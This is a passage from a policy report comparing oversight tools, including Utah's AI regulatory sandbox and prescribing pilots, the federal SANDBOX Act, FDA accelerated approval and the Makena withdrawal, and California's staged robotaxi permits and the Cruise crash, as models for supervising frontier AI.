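A developer could reply that training the model is one step in developing its own chatbot, and Article 57 does not expressly rule this out. The argument is fairly good for the last stages of training, when a developer adapts the model to a particular product, but much weaker for the main training run, which produces a model that may be used in hundreds of products nobody has yet designed.

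Even if the AI Office accepted the argument, the sandbox would give it little control over training. Entry is voluntary, and the Act does not require a developer to get permission before starting a training run. The office could suspend a test or remove the developer from the sandbox, but Article 57 gives it no power to stop the developer from continuing the same training outside the sandbox. That power would have to come from the office's separate authority over general-purpose models.

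A frontier developer would also have little reason to apply. Quicker conformity assessment would not help with a model, because only high-risk systems undergo it. Protection from fines would be worth more, but Article 57 does not make clear whether it would extend to the separate duties on general-purpose models. In exchange, the developer would have to show its training methods to the office that enforces those duties. Smaller firms would also get priority for advice, and the developer's own lawyers could probably provide the same advice.

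## Utah's AI sandbox and laws that expire

Officials in Utah can set aside a state rule for a company that wants to test an AI product, whereas European authorities cannot exempt a company from the AI Act. In 2024 the state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which signs "regulatory mitigation agreements". Each agreement relaxes specific state rules for one company and one product for a limited time, and in return the company supplies data and adopts safeguards. The law that created the office will expire in July 2027 unless legislators extend it again.

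### How the agreements work

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant relief only if the head of the agency that regulates the activity also signs. That agency is usually the state's Division of Professional Licensing, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The relief may be a full exemption, a cap on fines, or time to correct a breach before any penalty. The office signed its first agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, which makes a mental wellbeing app for teenagers. If the app entered conversations that only a licensed therapist may hold, the company had 30 days to fix the problem, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

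Healthcare companies, the main users so far, submit a short proposal and then a longer one of 20 to 50 pages or more. Outside reviewers with clinical and technical experience assess the longer version. As the office's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes, the company also provides a demonstration or test version, which staff can try to make fail. After launch, the company sends data every month and meets the office to discuss them. By the end of the eleventh month, it must report on safety, benefits and lessons learned, and it can ask for an extension or a change in the law.

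The Utah State Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) limits an agreement to 12 months but allows two one-year extensions, where the original law allowed one. The office must audit participants regularly and can end an agreement "at any time and for any reason". The ordinary rule then applies again, so a company that needed the exemption must stop the activity it covered. Because the company has no property right in the agreement, it would probably struggle to challenge the decision in court.

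The same amendments repealed a section requiring participants to report harm to consumers immediately, so that duty now applies only if a participant's agreement includes it. In pilots where AI starts new treatment, the office requires companies to report severe adverse events within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

The relief covers only state rules, and patients can still sue if the product injures them. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that both state and federal law technically bar AI programs from handling prescriptions, but that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Utah cannot waive federal law, so its prescribing pilots also depend on the FDA not intervening.

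### Renewing existing prescriptions

The office's best-documented pilot is with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. The agreement ran initially from October 2025 to October 2026. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances. The AI cannot change a dose or start a new drug. In the first phase, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacist. In the second, the AI can send renewals directly to the pharmacist, and the company checks a tenth of them.

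Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported results from the pilot's first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72, and the first physician agreed with roughly 66 of these. A second physician reviewed the remaining roughly six and agreed with the AI on about four. The AI referred the other 28 requests to a physician, and physicians judged roughly nine of those referrals too cautious.

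These figures are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The sample was small, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, although the office has begun an independent review. A second physician checked only the cases where the first had withheld approval, so the second check could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The physicians also judged each case on information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they might have missed it too.

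Agreement between doctors and software is also weak evidence of whether patients did well. About three months after launch, the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses to manipulation by users, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most of the work of measuring them to later phases.

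Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals where doctors had found it overly cautious. That may help patients, but the first-phase results would then come from a different version than the one operating with less supervision. Britain's MHRA faced a similar problem when the models underlying medical products changed.

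The office has since tightened the conditions for moving to the second phase. Doctronic originally needed 250 filled prescriptions in total, little more than one for each drug on the list. It now needs 250 within each group of medications and the office's approval. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

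Reviewing 250 cases cannot rule out uncommon errors. If reviewers find no serious errors in a sample of *n* independent cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 250 cases, that is 1.2 per cent, or about one serious error in every 83 prescriptions.

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly, and they let the pilot continue. The office and the board then formed a joint working group, which now comments on new proposals. The office could have ended the agreement without giving a reason, but chose to supervise the pilot more closely.

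A second company, Legion Health, has permission to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, the health law professor Michelle Mello said most of the drugs in Doctronic's pilot are low-risk. She was more worried about "scope creep", in which people agree to one use of AI and soon have far more of it than they intended.

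### Prescribing for new patients

By October 2026 the office had moved from prescription renewals to new prescriptions, authorising Nolla Health to let an AI assess acne and prescribe a treatment without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

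The office's own description of this type of pilot is stricter. At first, two physicians must independently approve each prescription. A company can apply to move to weekly reviews after hundreds of cases in which physicians agreed with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time and the AI never missed a "hard stop", a condition that requires it to hand the patient to a human. Later, physicians must audit at least a tenth of cases each month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants relief only for the service outlined in Nolla's attached proposal, so the company must follow whichever version appears in that proposal.

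A patient count shows only how much experience the company has, whereas an agreement rate also depends on how well the AI performed. A hundred prescriptions without a serious error would still be consistent with a serious error rate of up to 3 per cent, and 500 with a rate of up to 0.6 per cent. That may be acceptable for acne creams, because the AI can prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin and must block or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases. The same numbers would be weak evidence of safety if the AI were prescribing drugs that could kill a patient.

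Nolla's pilot is too new to have results. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that the state had approved three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. Utah is authorising riskier uses before it has published good evidence on the benefits of the first pilot. It has kept the possible harm small by restricting which drugs and patients are included, much as the FCA limited the number of customers in a trial.

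### The case for temporary laws

The agreements are temporary so that the state can learn from them before changing its rules for everyone. Gersen makes the same argument for making whole statutes temporary. A legislature knows little about a new risk, and a permanent law would lock in its first guess. A temporary law lets legislators decide again after they have seen how it works.

In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás defends the related idea of experimental laws. An experimental law applies to only some people or places for a limited time, and an evaluation at the end helps legislators decide whether to extend it to everyone. Ranchordás thinks treating similar people differently, which may seem unfair, can be justified if it is temporary and the government needs it to learn something. She wants legislators to set the aims and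 the method of evaluation in advance.

Utah's agreements fit this description fairly well, with published safety benchmarks and a set end date. But the office chooses from the companies that apply, and a pilot doesn't randomly assign patients to the AI or to a doctor. A pilot can therefore show that a product seems safe enough to continue, but not that patients did better than they would have without it.

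### How Utah renewed its own law

The Utah State Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) took effect on 1 May 2024 and set the chapter on the office and its sandbox to expire exactly a year later unless legislators acted. A separate section, which stops companies from escaping consumer protection law by blaming their AI, had no end date.

Legislators had little to learn from in the 2025 session, since the office had signed its first agreement only the previous December. The expiry date led them to pass *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), which only extended the deadline to 1 July 2027. They made the substantial improvements in 2026, when no deadline was near, by adding the duty to audit participants and the second extension.

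The office did help legislators learn through its research and reporting. It spent its first months studying AI in mental health, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* credits that work with leading to Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots. The office also reports its findings and agreements to a legislative committee every November. This learning came from having staff with a subject to study, which a permanent office could also have provided.

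The AI Policy Act's next deadline comes without a formal review. Utah keeps two lists of expiring provisions, and a committee reviews only those on the first. The legislature's *2026 Interim Sunset Reviews* (2026) puts the Act on the second, under "Provisions Repealed Without Review". Gersen's argument depends on legislators using what they have learned. They can still examine the Act in their 2027 session, but they are not required to.

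Expiry could also disrupt agreements already in force. Nolla's 12 months begin when it launches, so its agreement will run beyond 1 July 2027. If the Act lapsed, the office that audits Nolla would no longer exist. The agreement lets the office require an amendment when the law changes, but it could not do so once abolished. Nolla might lose its permission, or patients might use its product for a time without anyone supervising it.

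### Whether a deadline improves a law

Sunset reviews have had mixed results elsewhere. Dozens of American states adopted them for their agencies from 1976, but *Sunset: A Survey and Analysis of the State Experience* (Kearney, 1990) found that about a third had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews take a lot of time, and many agencies survive them. Texas has had more success, abolishing dozens of agencies since 1977. Its reviews are carried out by a permanent commission with its own staff. This supports the WFD's proposal for an independent reviewer, though Texas may also have been keener than other states to cut its agencies.

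The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded surveillance after the attacks of September 2001, shows both outcomes. Congress had set 16 of its provisions to expire, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. In 2015, another deadline helped opponents end the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, had revealed two years earlier. The deadline forced a decision, but the crucial information came from a leak rather than a scheduled review.

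An expiry date can also end a law that most legislators want to keep. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from lawsuits when they shared signs of computer attacks with one another and with the government. It expired on 30 September 2025, even though a House committee had unanimously approved a ten-year renewal. Senator Rand Paul had blocked quick passage in the Senate, and the federal government then shut down in a dispute over spending. Congress revived the law in November, but only until the end of January 2026.

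During the lapse, companies that found traces of an attack had a new legal reason not to share them. It is hard to know how much sharing fell, since companies do not publish what they withhold. The law's supporters had to bargain just to renew it, because anyone who could delay the renewal could demand something in return.

When a law expires, it hurts whoever needs the law to continue. If Utah's sandbox lapses, this would include, among others, companies whose products depend on an exemption. If a law requiring developers to give information to a supervisor lapses, the supervisor loses its right to that information. Developers who dislike such a law only have to block its renewal, which is usually easier than passing a repeal. A sunset clause on safety duties therefore favours the industry unless something stricter takes effect when the duties end.

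### The federal SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a federal version of the sandbox in September 2025. Under his SANDBOX Act, a company could ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal regulations that hindered an AI product. The company would have to describe the risks to health, safety and consumers and how it would reduce them. The office would pass the request to the agency responsible for each regulation. If an agency missed its deadline to respond, the office would assume it had no objection. A company could appeal a refusal to the office.

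A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for ten years in total. Utah's agreements can last three years at most. Ten years is much longer than anyone needs to test a typical AI product, and a company could build its whole business around a waiver in that time. Officials would then be reluctant to end the waiver, because doing so would harm the company's customers and employees.

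Supporters argue that many agency rules predate modern AI and can block useful products without protecting anyone. They also want American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Waiver requests would show Congress which rules cause the most trouble. The federal government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already recommended that agencies set up sandboxes in which companies share their data and results.

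The bill was still a proposal in September 2026, when the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* that the bill would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation and that promoting innovation was a pretext. The bill's appeal process lends this some support. In Utah, no pilot can start unless the agency that regulates the activity signs the agreement, whereas the federal bill would let a White House office overrule the specialist agency, even though the office knows much less about medicines or aircraft.

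Neither scheme would give officials much more control over the training of frontier models than the EU's sandboxes do. Utah can set conditions for Nolla because prescribing without a licence is otherwise illegal. No comparable rule prohibits training a frontier model, so a developer would not need a waiver.

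## Medicines approved on condition of later evidence

Companies need regulators' approval to sell a new medicine in the United States or the European Union. Approval normally requires trials showing that the drug helps patients, but people with a fatal disease may not live long enough to see the results. Both therefore approve some drugs early and require the company to finish the research afterwards. The American scheme dates from 1992 and the European one from 2006, so there is a long record of whether companies meet such conditions and what regulators do when they don't.

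### How the two schemes work

Every drug trial measures outcomes called endpoints. For a regular American approval, the endpoint is usually something that matters directly to patients, such as living longer. Under accelerated approval, which is only for serious or life-threatening conditions, the FDA can instead accept a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory or imaging result that researchers expect to predict a real benefit. For example, a shrinking tumour may mean that a cancer patient will live longer, and doctors can measure it much earlier than survival. The FDA can also accept an early clinical result, such as a longer pregnancy as a predictor of a baby's health.

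The FDA has to judge that the effect is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Neither federal law nor the FDA defines "reasonably likely", according to *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general.

After approval, the company can sell the drug, but neither it nor the FDA yet knows whether the drug works. The company must therefore run a confirmatory trial to test whether the predicted benefit is real, even if it would prefer not to know. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval into a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the approval after offering the company a hearing, but the law does not require it to do so.

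The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses a drug, and the European Commission grants the conditional marketing authorisation. *A Statistical Concept for Conditional Marketing Authorisation* lists four requirements. The drug's benefits must outweigh its risks, the company must be likely to supply full data later, and the drug must fill an unmet medical need. The benefit of having it immediately must also exceed the risk of acting on incomplete data.

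The company receives "specific obligations", mostly further trials with due dates. The authorisation lasts one year, as *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* explains, and the authorities can renew it annually until the company supplies the data and qualifies for a standard authorisation. A European authorisation therefore lapses unless the authorities renew it, whereas an American one continues until the FDA withdraws it.

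### How often companies meet the conditions

Most of the evidence concerns cancer drugs, which receive the majority of these approvals. Researchers count "indications", or uses of a drug for a particular disease, so one drug can appear several times. Two of the main American studies come from a Harvard group that includes the physician and lawyer Aaron Kesselheim. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers all accelerated cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) looks more closely at those from 2013 to 2017. For Europe, *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) examines every cancer drug that received a conditional authorisation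 in those years.

| Study | Sample and follow-up | Converted | Withdrawn | Still conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 American indications, to August 2024 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 American indications, more than five years each | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues | 26 European drugs, to March 2025 | 38% | 8% | 54% |

The European drugs look worse partly because some had been on the market for little more than two years. Ten of the 14 drugs that were still conditional had not yet reached their last due date. Regulators had built much of the delay into the authorisations by allowing a median of almost four years for the final piece of evidence. The estimated median time to conversion or withdrawal was about four and a half years. Only one of the 26 drugs, the myeloma treatment belantamab mafodotin, left the scheme after a recommendation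 against annual renewal.

Many companies also miss their deadlines. HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found that 104 of 278 American approvals had unfinished trials in May 2022, and that 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Medicare and Medicaid, America's main public health insurance programmes, spent more than $18 billion over four years on the drugs with late trials.

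An older comparison, *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value*, followed approvals until December 2018. Half of the European approvals with clinical obligations had met them all, but only one had done so on time. Of 17 American approvals, five had met their obligations on time and eight late. The American figures somewhat overstate compliance, because the FDA counted obligations as fulfilled on time if it had released the company from them.

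### How many drugs help patients

A company can satisfy the FDA without showing that patients live longer or feel better. The FDA converted 29 of the 46 approvals in the sample, but Liu and colleagues found that only 20 indications in the sample had shown an improvement in survival or quality of life, so at least nine conversions lacked such proof. Of all 48 conversions between 2013 and 2023, 21 relied on progression-free survival, the time before a cancer grows or spreads, and one followed a negative trial. Some of these drugs may still prolong life, since larger or longer trials could find a benefit that the first ones missed.

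In the European study, only three of the 18 drugs with a rating were judged to offer substantial benefit. But the ratings used the evidence available at approval, which mostly came from trials of about 100 patients with no comparison group. They therefore reflect how little regulators knew then, much more than how well the drugs eventually worked.

*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Medicare patients gained about 76,000 years of life from early access between 2012 and 2022, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68 per cent of the gain. More than half of the roughly 179,000 patients received drugs for uses with no demonstrated survival benefit. If the FDA had refused every early approval, it would have avoided the spending on those uses, but patients would have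 lost the gains from the three successful approvals.

### Makena's twelve years on the market

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate* reports that in the trial behind its approval, 36.3 per cent of women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9 per cent on a placebo. The trial did not show that the babies were healthier, and was not designed to test that. The FDA's statistical reviewer doubted that one trial was enough. After three rounds of review, the reviewer agreed to leave most of the remaining concerns to a confirmatory trial, and the FDA approved Makena in February 2011.

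The confirmatory trial took until late 2018. It included 1,708 women, almost four times as many as the first trial, and found neither fewer premature births nor healthier babies. The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 in favour of withdrawal, but the company refused to withdraw the drug. In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre formally proposed to end the approval. Within days the company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later.

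Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, describes the arguments over whether to withdraw Makena. Covis, which by then owned the drug, accepted that the trial had not confirmed a benefit, but argued that the women in it had been at lower risk than those in the first trial. It also pointed to a subgroup of 87 who seemed to have benefited. FDA staff reanalysed the data and found no effect in any subgroup they had planned to examine. The advisers voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal. Several stressed that the trial had not proved Makena useless, but thought the FDA should not leave a drug on sale without good evidence that it worked.

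Covis then offered to stop selling Makena after winding down sales over several months. The FDA refused and ended the approval immediately, in April 2023. Perrone (2023) reported in *FDA orders immediate withdrawal of only drug approved for preterm birth prevention* that this was the first time the agency had formally forced such a drug off the market. In earlier cases, manufacturers had given in once the FDA made its intentions clear.

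The FDA had the crucial evidence on Makena more than three years before it removed the drug. During that time women risked side effects such as blood clots, and the public kept paying for the treatment. Medicaid spent nearly $700 million on it from 2018 to 2021, according to an inspector general's estimate reported by Managed Healthcare Executive. Doctors responded before the drug was removed, and its use fell by 45 per cent after the trial results appeared.

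### Why the regulator's leverage falls after approval

Before approval, a company earns nothing from its drug, so it has a strong reason to do whatever the FDA asks. Afterwards it earns money even if the confirmatory trial makes no progress, and a company that doubts its own drug may prefer to finish late. Consistent with this, Tibau and colleagues found that drugs whose confirmatory trials showed a high benefit took a median of 2.3 years to convert to regular approval, compared with 3.9 years for the others. But large benefits also show up sooner in a trial, which could produce the same pattern without any deliberate delay.

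Approval also makes the missing evidence harder to collect. Patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. At the Makena hearing, the patient representative said she would find a way to get the drug if it were on the market. Most women in the confirmatory trial were outside the United States, and Covis cited this to question the result.

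Meanwhile, doctors and patients come to rely on the drug. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had backed Makena, and one of its leaders complained in Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023) that the withdrawal left patients with no approved treatment for preterm birth. Appeals from doctors and patients also made it hard to withdraw midodrine, another American drug of doubtful efficacy, according to *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval*. Japan's conditional approvals for regenerative medicines avoid part of this problem by lapsing automatically if the company does not win standard approval in time.

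Insurers may still have leverage after the regulator has lost much of its own. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, over the objections of its own statistics office. The next year Medicare decided to cover it only for patients in certain trials, and the manufacturer stopped selling it in 2024. Spain's public health system has been less demanding, agreeing to pay for 22 of the 26 European cancer drugs, often before regulators had decided whether to convert their conditional authorisations into standard ones.

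### The 2022 reform

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it approves a drug. The FDA can also set enrolment targets and deadlines, and companies must report their progress about every 180 days. If a company does not pursue the trial diligently, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval through a faster procedure. This procedure did not apply to Makena because its withdrawal case had already begun.

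Under the FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a confirmatory trial must have a reasonable completion date, must have started enrolling patients, and must be likely to finish on time, given the company's progress and plans. If recruitment would be especially hard after approval, the FDA may require the company to finish enrolling patients first. It may make exceptions for some rare diseases.

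The reform lets the FDA make demands while the company still needs its approval. In March 2024 the agency rejected Regeneron's cancer drug odronextamab because of enrolment problems in its confirmatory trials, as BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials 'Underway'?* reported. Past approvals suggest that the reform will save time. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion to full approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was under way at the time of the initial approval and 5.6 years when it was not. Some of that difference is probably because companies that start trials early are better prepared or more confident in their drug.

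An early start does not help if the FDA approves drugs on very weak evidence. In 2016 its review team opposed eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, because the drug had too small an effect on the surrogate endpoint. The head of the drug centre overruled the team, partly because she feared the company would otherwise run out of money for research. The confirmatory trial was due in 2021 but was still unfinished when HHS OIG published its report in January 2025. By then the FDA had approved three similar drugs based on the same endpoint, and a reviewer of one of them felt bound by the earlier decisions. HHS OIG recommended that the FDA specify when an internal council must advise on such cases. The FDA disagreed, and the recommendation was closed without action in May 2026.

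### What a similar scheme for frontier models would need

The FDA won the Makena case partly because it had agreed with the company in advance on what the trial would measure. Covis could not deny that the trial had failed, and its later analysis of 87 women persuaded few advisers. Frontier AI has no equivalent endpoints. Developers and governments run many evaluations, but nobody has established which scores reliably predict serious harm after release. Even in cancer research, many surrogate endpoints predict survival poorly after decades of study.

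The FDA could also check Covis's arguments by reanalysing the trial data. Government testers can examine some frontier models, but the summaries developers send California leave out the underlying data.

Reanalysis requires a large expert staff. The FDA's reviewers include physicians, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists, and drug companies have helped pay for them through fees since 1992. Governments have far fewer specialists who can assess frontier models, and no fee system on that scale funds them. Fees would be the easiest of these features to copy, because the leading developers could afford them. But they would make the supervisor partly dependent on the companies it oversees.

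A government could adapt the 2022 reform by refusing permission to release a model until the developer had funded and started the required safety tests. Tests after release would be less informative than a drug trial. A trial can count premature births because they are common, but it cannot measure the rate of a catastrophe that may happen only once. Developers also keep changing their models, whereas a drug stays the same during its trial. Withdrawing approval would achieve less than it did for Makena, because doctors had only a limited supply of the drug left, but people could keep copying a model's weights once they were published.

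## Staged permits for driverless cars in California

California licenses driverless cars in stages, and officials can suspend a company's permit at any stage. In October 2023 they suspended the permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), 22 days after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a street. Officials said Cruise did not tell them about the dragging at first, but they acted quickly once they knew. By comparison, the FDA took more than three years to remove the drug Makena from the market after its confirmatory trial failed.

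### The ladder of permits

Two state agencies regulate driverless cars in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads. The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. The DMV's conditions are in its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, both revised in April 2026.

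| Step | Who grants it | What the company needs first | Reports and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Tests under controlled conditions, a safety case and $5 million of financial cover | Two-year permit; no fares; monthly reports of system failures |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and a safety case | Two-year permit; no fares; approved areas, speeds and hours only; monthly reports of cars stuck in traffic |
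| Commercial use without a driver | DMV | 50,000 miles of testing without a driver, and a safety case | No end date; approved areas, speeds and hours only; quarterly reports |
| Paid rides without a driver | Utilities commission | The DMV's commercial permit, 30 days on the road with it, and a passenger safety plan | Quarterly data; a new safety plan before the service expands |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For each driverless permit, the company also lists the conditions its cars can handle, such as particular streets, speeds, hours and weather. It has to apply again before adding an area, extending its hours or raising the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, and usually needs another 25,000 miles of testing first. A software update does not by itself require a new application. The company only has to notify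 city governments, which have no veto.

Most of the evidence comes from the company, which reports its own mileage and failures and certifies that it is satisfied the cars are safe. The DMV can request more information and consult outside experts, but the rules do not require it to test a car itself. The DMV therefore relies heavily on the company's work, but this differs from delegated certification, in which the manufacturer's own staff carry out checks on the regulator's behalf.

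The mileage requirement can weed out poor systems but cannot show that a good one is safe. If a car completes 50,000 miles without a serious crash, the calculation used earlier for Utah's prescriptions implies that its true rate of serious crashes could still be as high as one in about 17,000 miles. Many Americans drive that far in little more than a year. Much of the public's protection therefore comes from the limits on where and when the cars operate. Failure reports also become less frequent at the commercial stage, when the cars are likely to encounter far more people, although crash reports stay on the federal timetable throughout.

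### How Cruise's service grew

Cruise received the state's first permit for paid driverless rides in June 2022. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19137* (2022) approved a service on selected San Francisco streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., outside the dense downtown core. Cruise had proposed up to 30 cars, which would not operate in heavy rain or fog. The commission admitted that it had too little data to weigh the safety risks of driverless cars against their benefits, so a small night-time service was a reasonable start.

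San Francisco's transport agencies had urged the commission to investigate further, because Cruise's cars sometimes stopped in traffic lanes to pick up passengers. Cruise replied that several of the city's concerns, including how its cars recognised legal parking spaces and responded to emergency vehicles, were matters for the DMV. This shows a weakness of dividing oversight between two agencies, since a company can answer an objection at one by saying that it is a matter for the other.

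On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) allowed Cruise to expand the service. San Francisco had wanted the commission to set safety requirements first, and the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) called the result an "unlimited expansion". The crash happened less than two months later, at about 9.30 p.m. The 2022 permit would not have allowed paid rides at that hour, although Cruise had a separate permit for driverless testing.

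### The crash and the missing footage

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk, knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car and fled. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, moving about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour. Fortune (2024) reported that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side collision.

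Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not disclose that the car had moved again. A Cruise employee called an analyst at the utilities commission. In a sworn statement to the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), the analyst recalled hearing that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote staff, but nothing about the dragging.

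The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. It asked Cruise for the rest of the footage, which arrived on 13 October. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), the commission requested video on 5 October, heard six days later that the DMV was trying to get a longer version, and received the full video on 19 October.

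On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial use and driverless testing, effective immediately. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could demand a hearing within three weeks, but the suspension would stay in force until Cruise showed that it had corrected the problems. Because the commission's permit depended on the DMV's, Cruise also lost the right to offer driverless rides to passengers.

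That day Cruise claimed in a blog post that it had "proactively shared" the full video with its regulators. The commission called this misleading. Its analyst Dilgassa (2023) declared under penalty of perjury that Cruise had supplied the footage only in response to a formal request.

### The law firm's report and the penalties

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents. According to Cruise, they found that the evidence did not establish that anyone intended to deceive regulators in the 3 October briefings, and that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that included the dragging. The second finding conflicts with the DMV's description of the footage. Even if the lawyers are right, the DMV's officials left the meeting without learning that the car had moved again.

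The report, published in January 2024, still criticised Cruise severely. In a passage quoted by The Autopian, it blamed poor leadership and mistakes of judgement for the company's focus on correcting news stories about who caused the crash instead of making sure officials knew the facts. Welch (2024), in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle*, reported that the lawyers also found that executives had an adversarial attitude to regulators.

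The investigation was thorough but not independent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length, but Smith (2024) found nothing in it about GM's.

The state's fine was small. Cruise first offered the commission $75,000, and in June 2024 agreed to pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum penalty, and that Cruise also agreed to send the commission reports of its collisions in California. In an earlier ruling, the commission had cited a public utilities law with fines of up to $100,000 for each offence, but the settlement used the daily rate for passenger carriers.

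Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2024 that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating Cruise. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, over incomplete crash reports. In November it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a criminal fine of $500,000. This admission concerned a written report, while the law firm's finding about intent had covered only the spoken briefings.

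These fines totalled about $2.1 million, which GM could easily afford. Losing the permits shut down Cruise's entire driverless business in California. GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing growing competition and the time and money they would need.

### Why the DMV could act but not sooner

The DMV could stop Cruise's driverless cars because no company may run such cars on public roads without a permit. It did not have to persuade a court first, as it might have if it had relied on suing the company afterwards. It also did not have to prove that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. Few people depended on robotaxis to get around, so suspending them caused much less disruption than withdrawing a medicine would.

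However, Cruise controlled the recordings, and the first video ended before the dragging, so officials could not have discovered it from that footage. The DMV waited 11 days for the complete video and then took another 11 to issue its order. Cruise's driverless cars could legally stay on the road throughout, even though the same mistake might have happened again.

The truth came out fairly quickly because the crash happened in public. The victim was badly hurt, newspapers covered the story, and several agencies were asking questions. The commission's analyst had already read about the crash when Cruise called. Cruise also could not prevent one agency, which knew about the second movement, from telling another.

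### What the 2026 rules added

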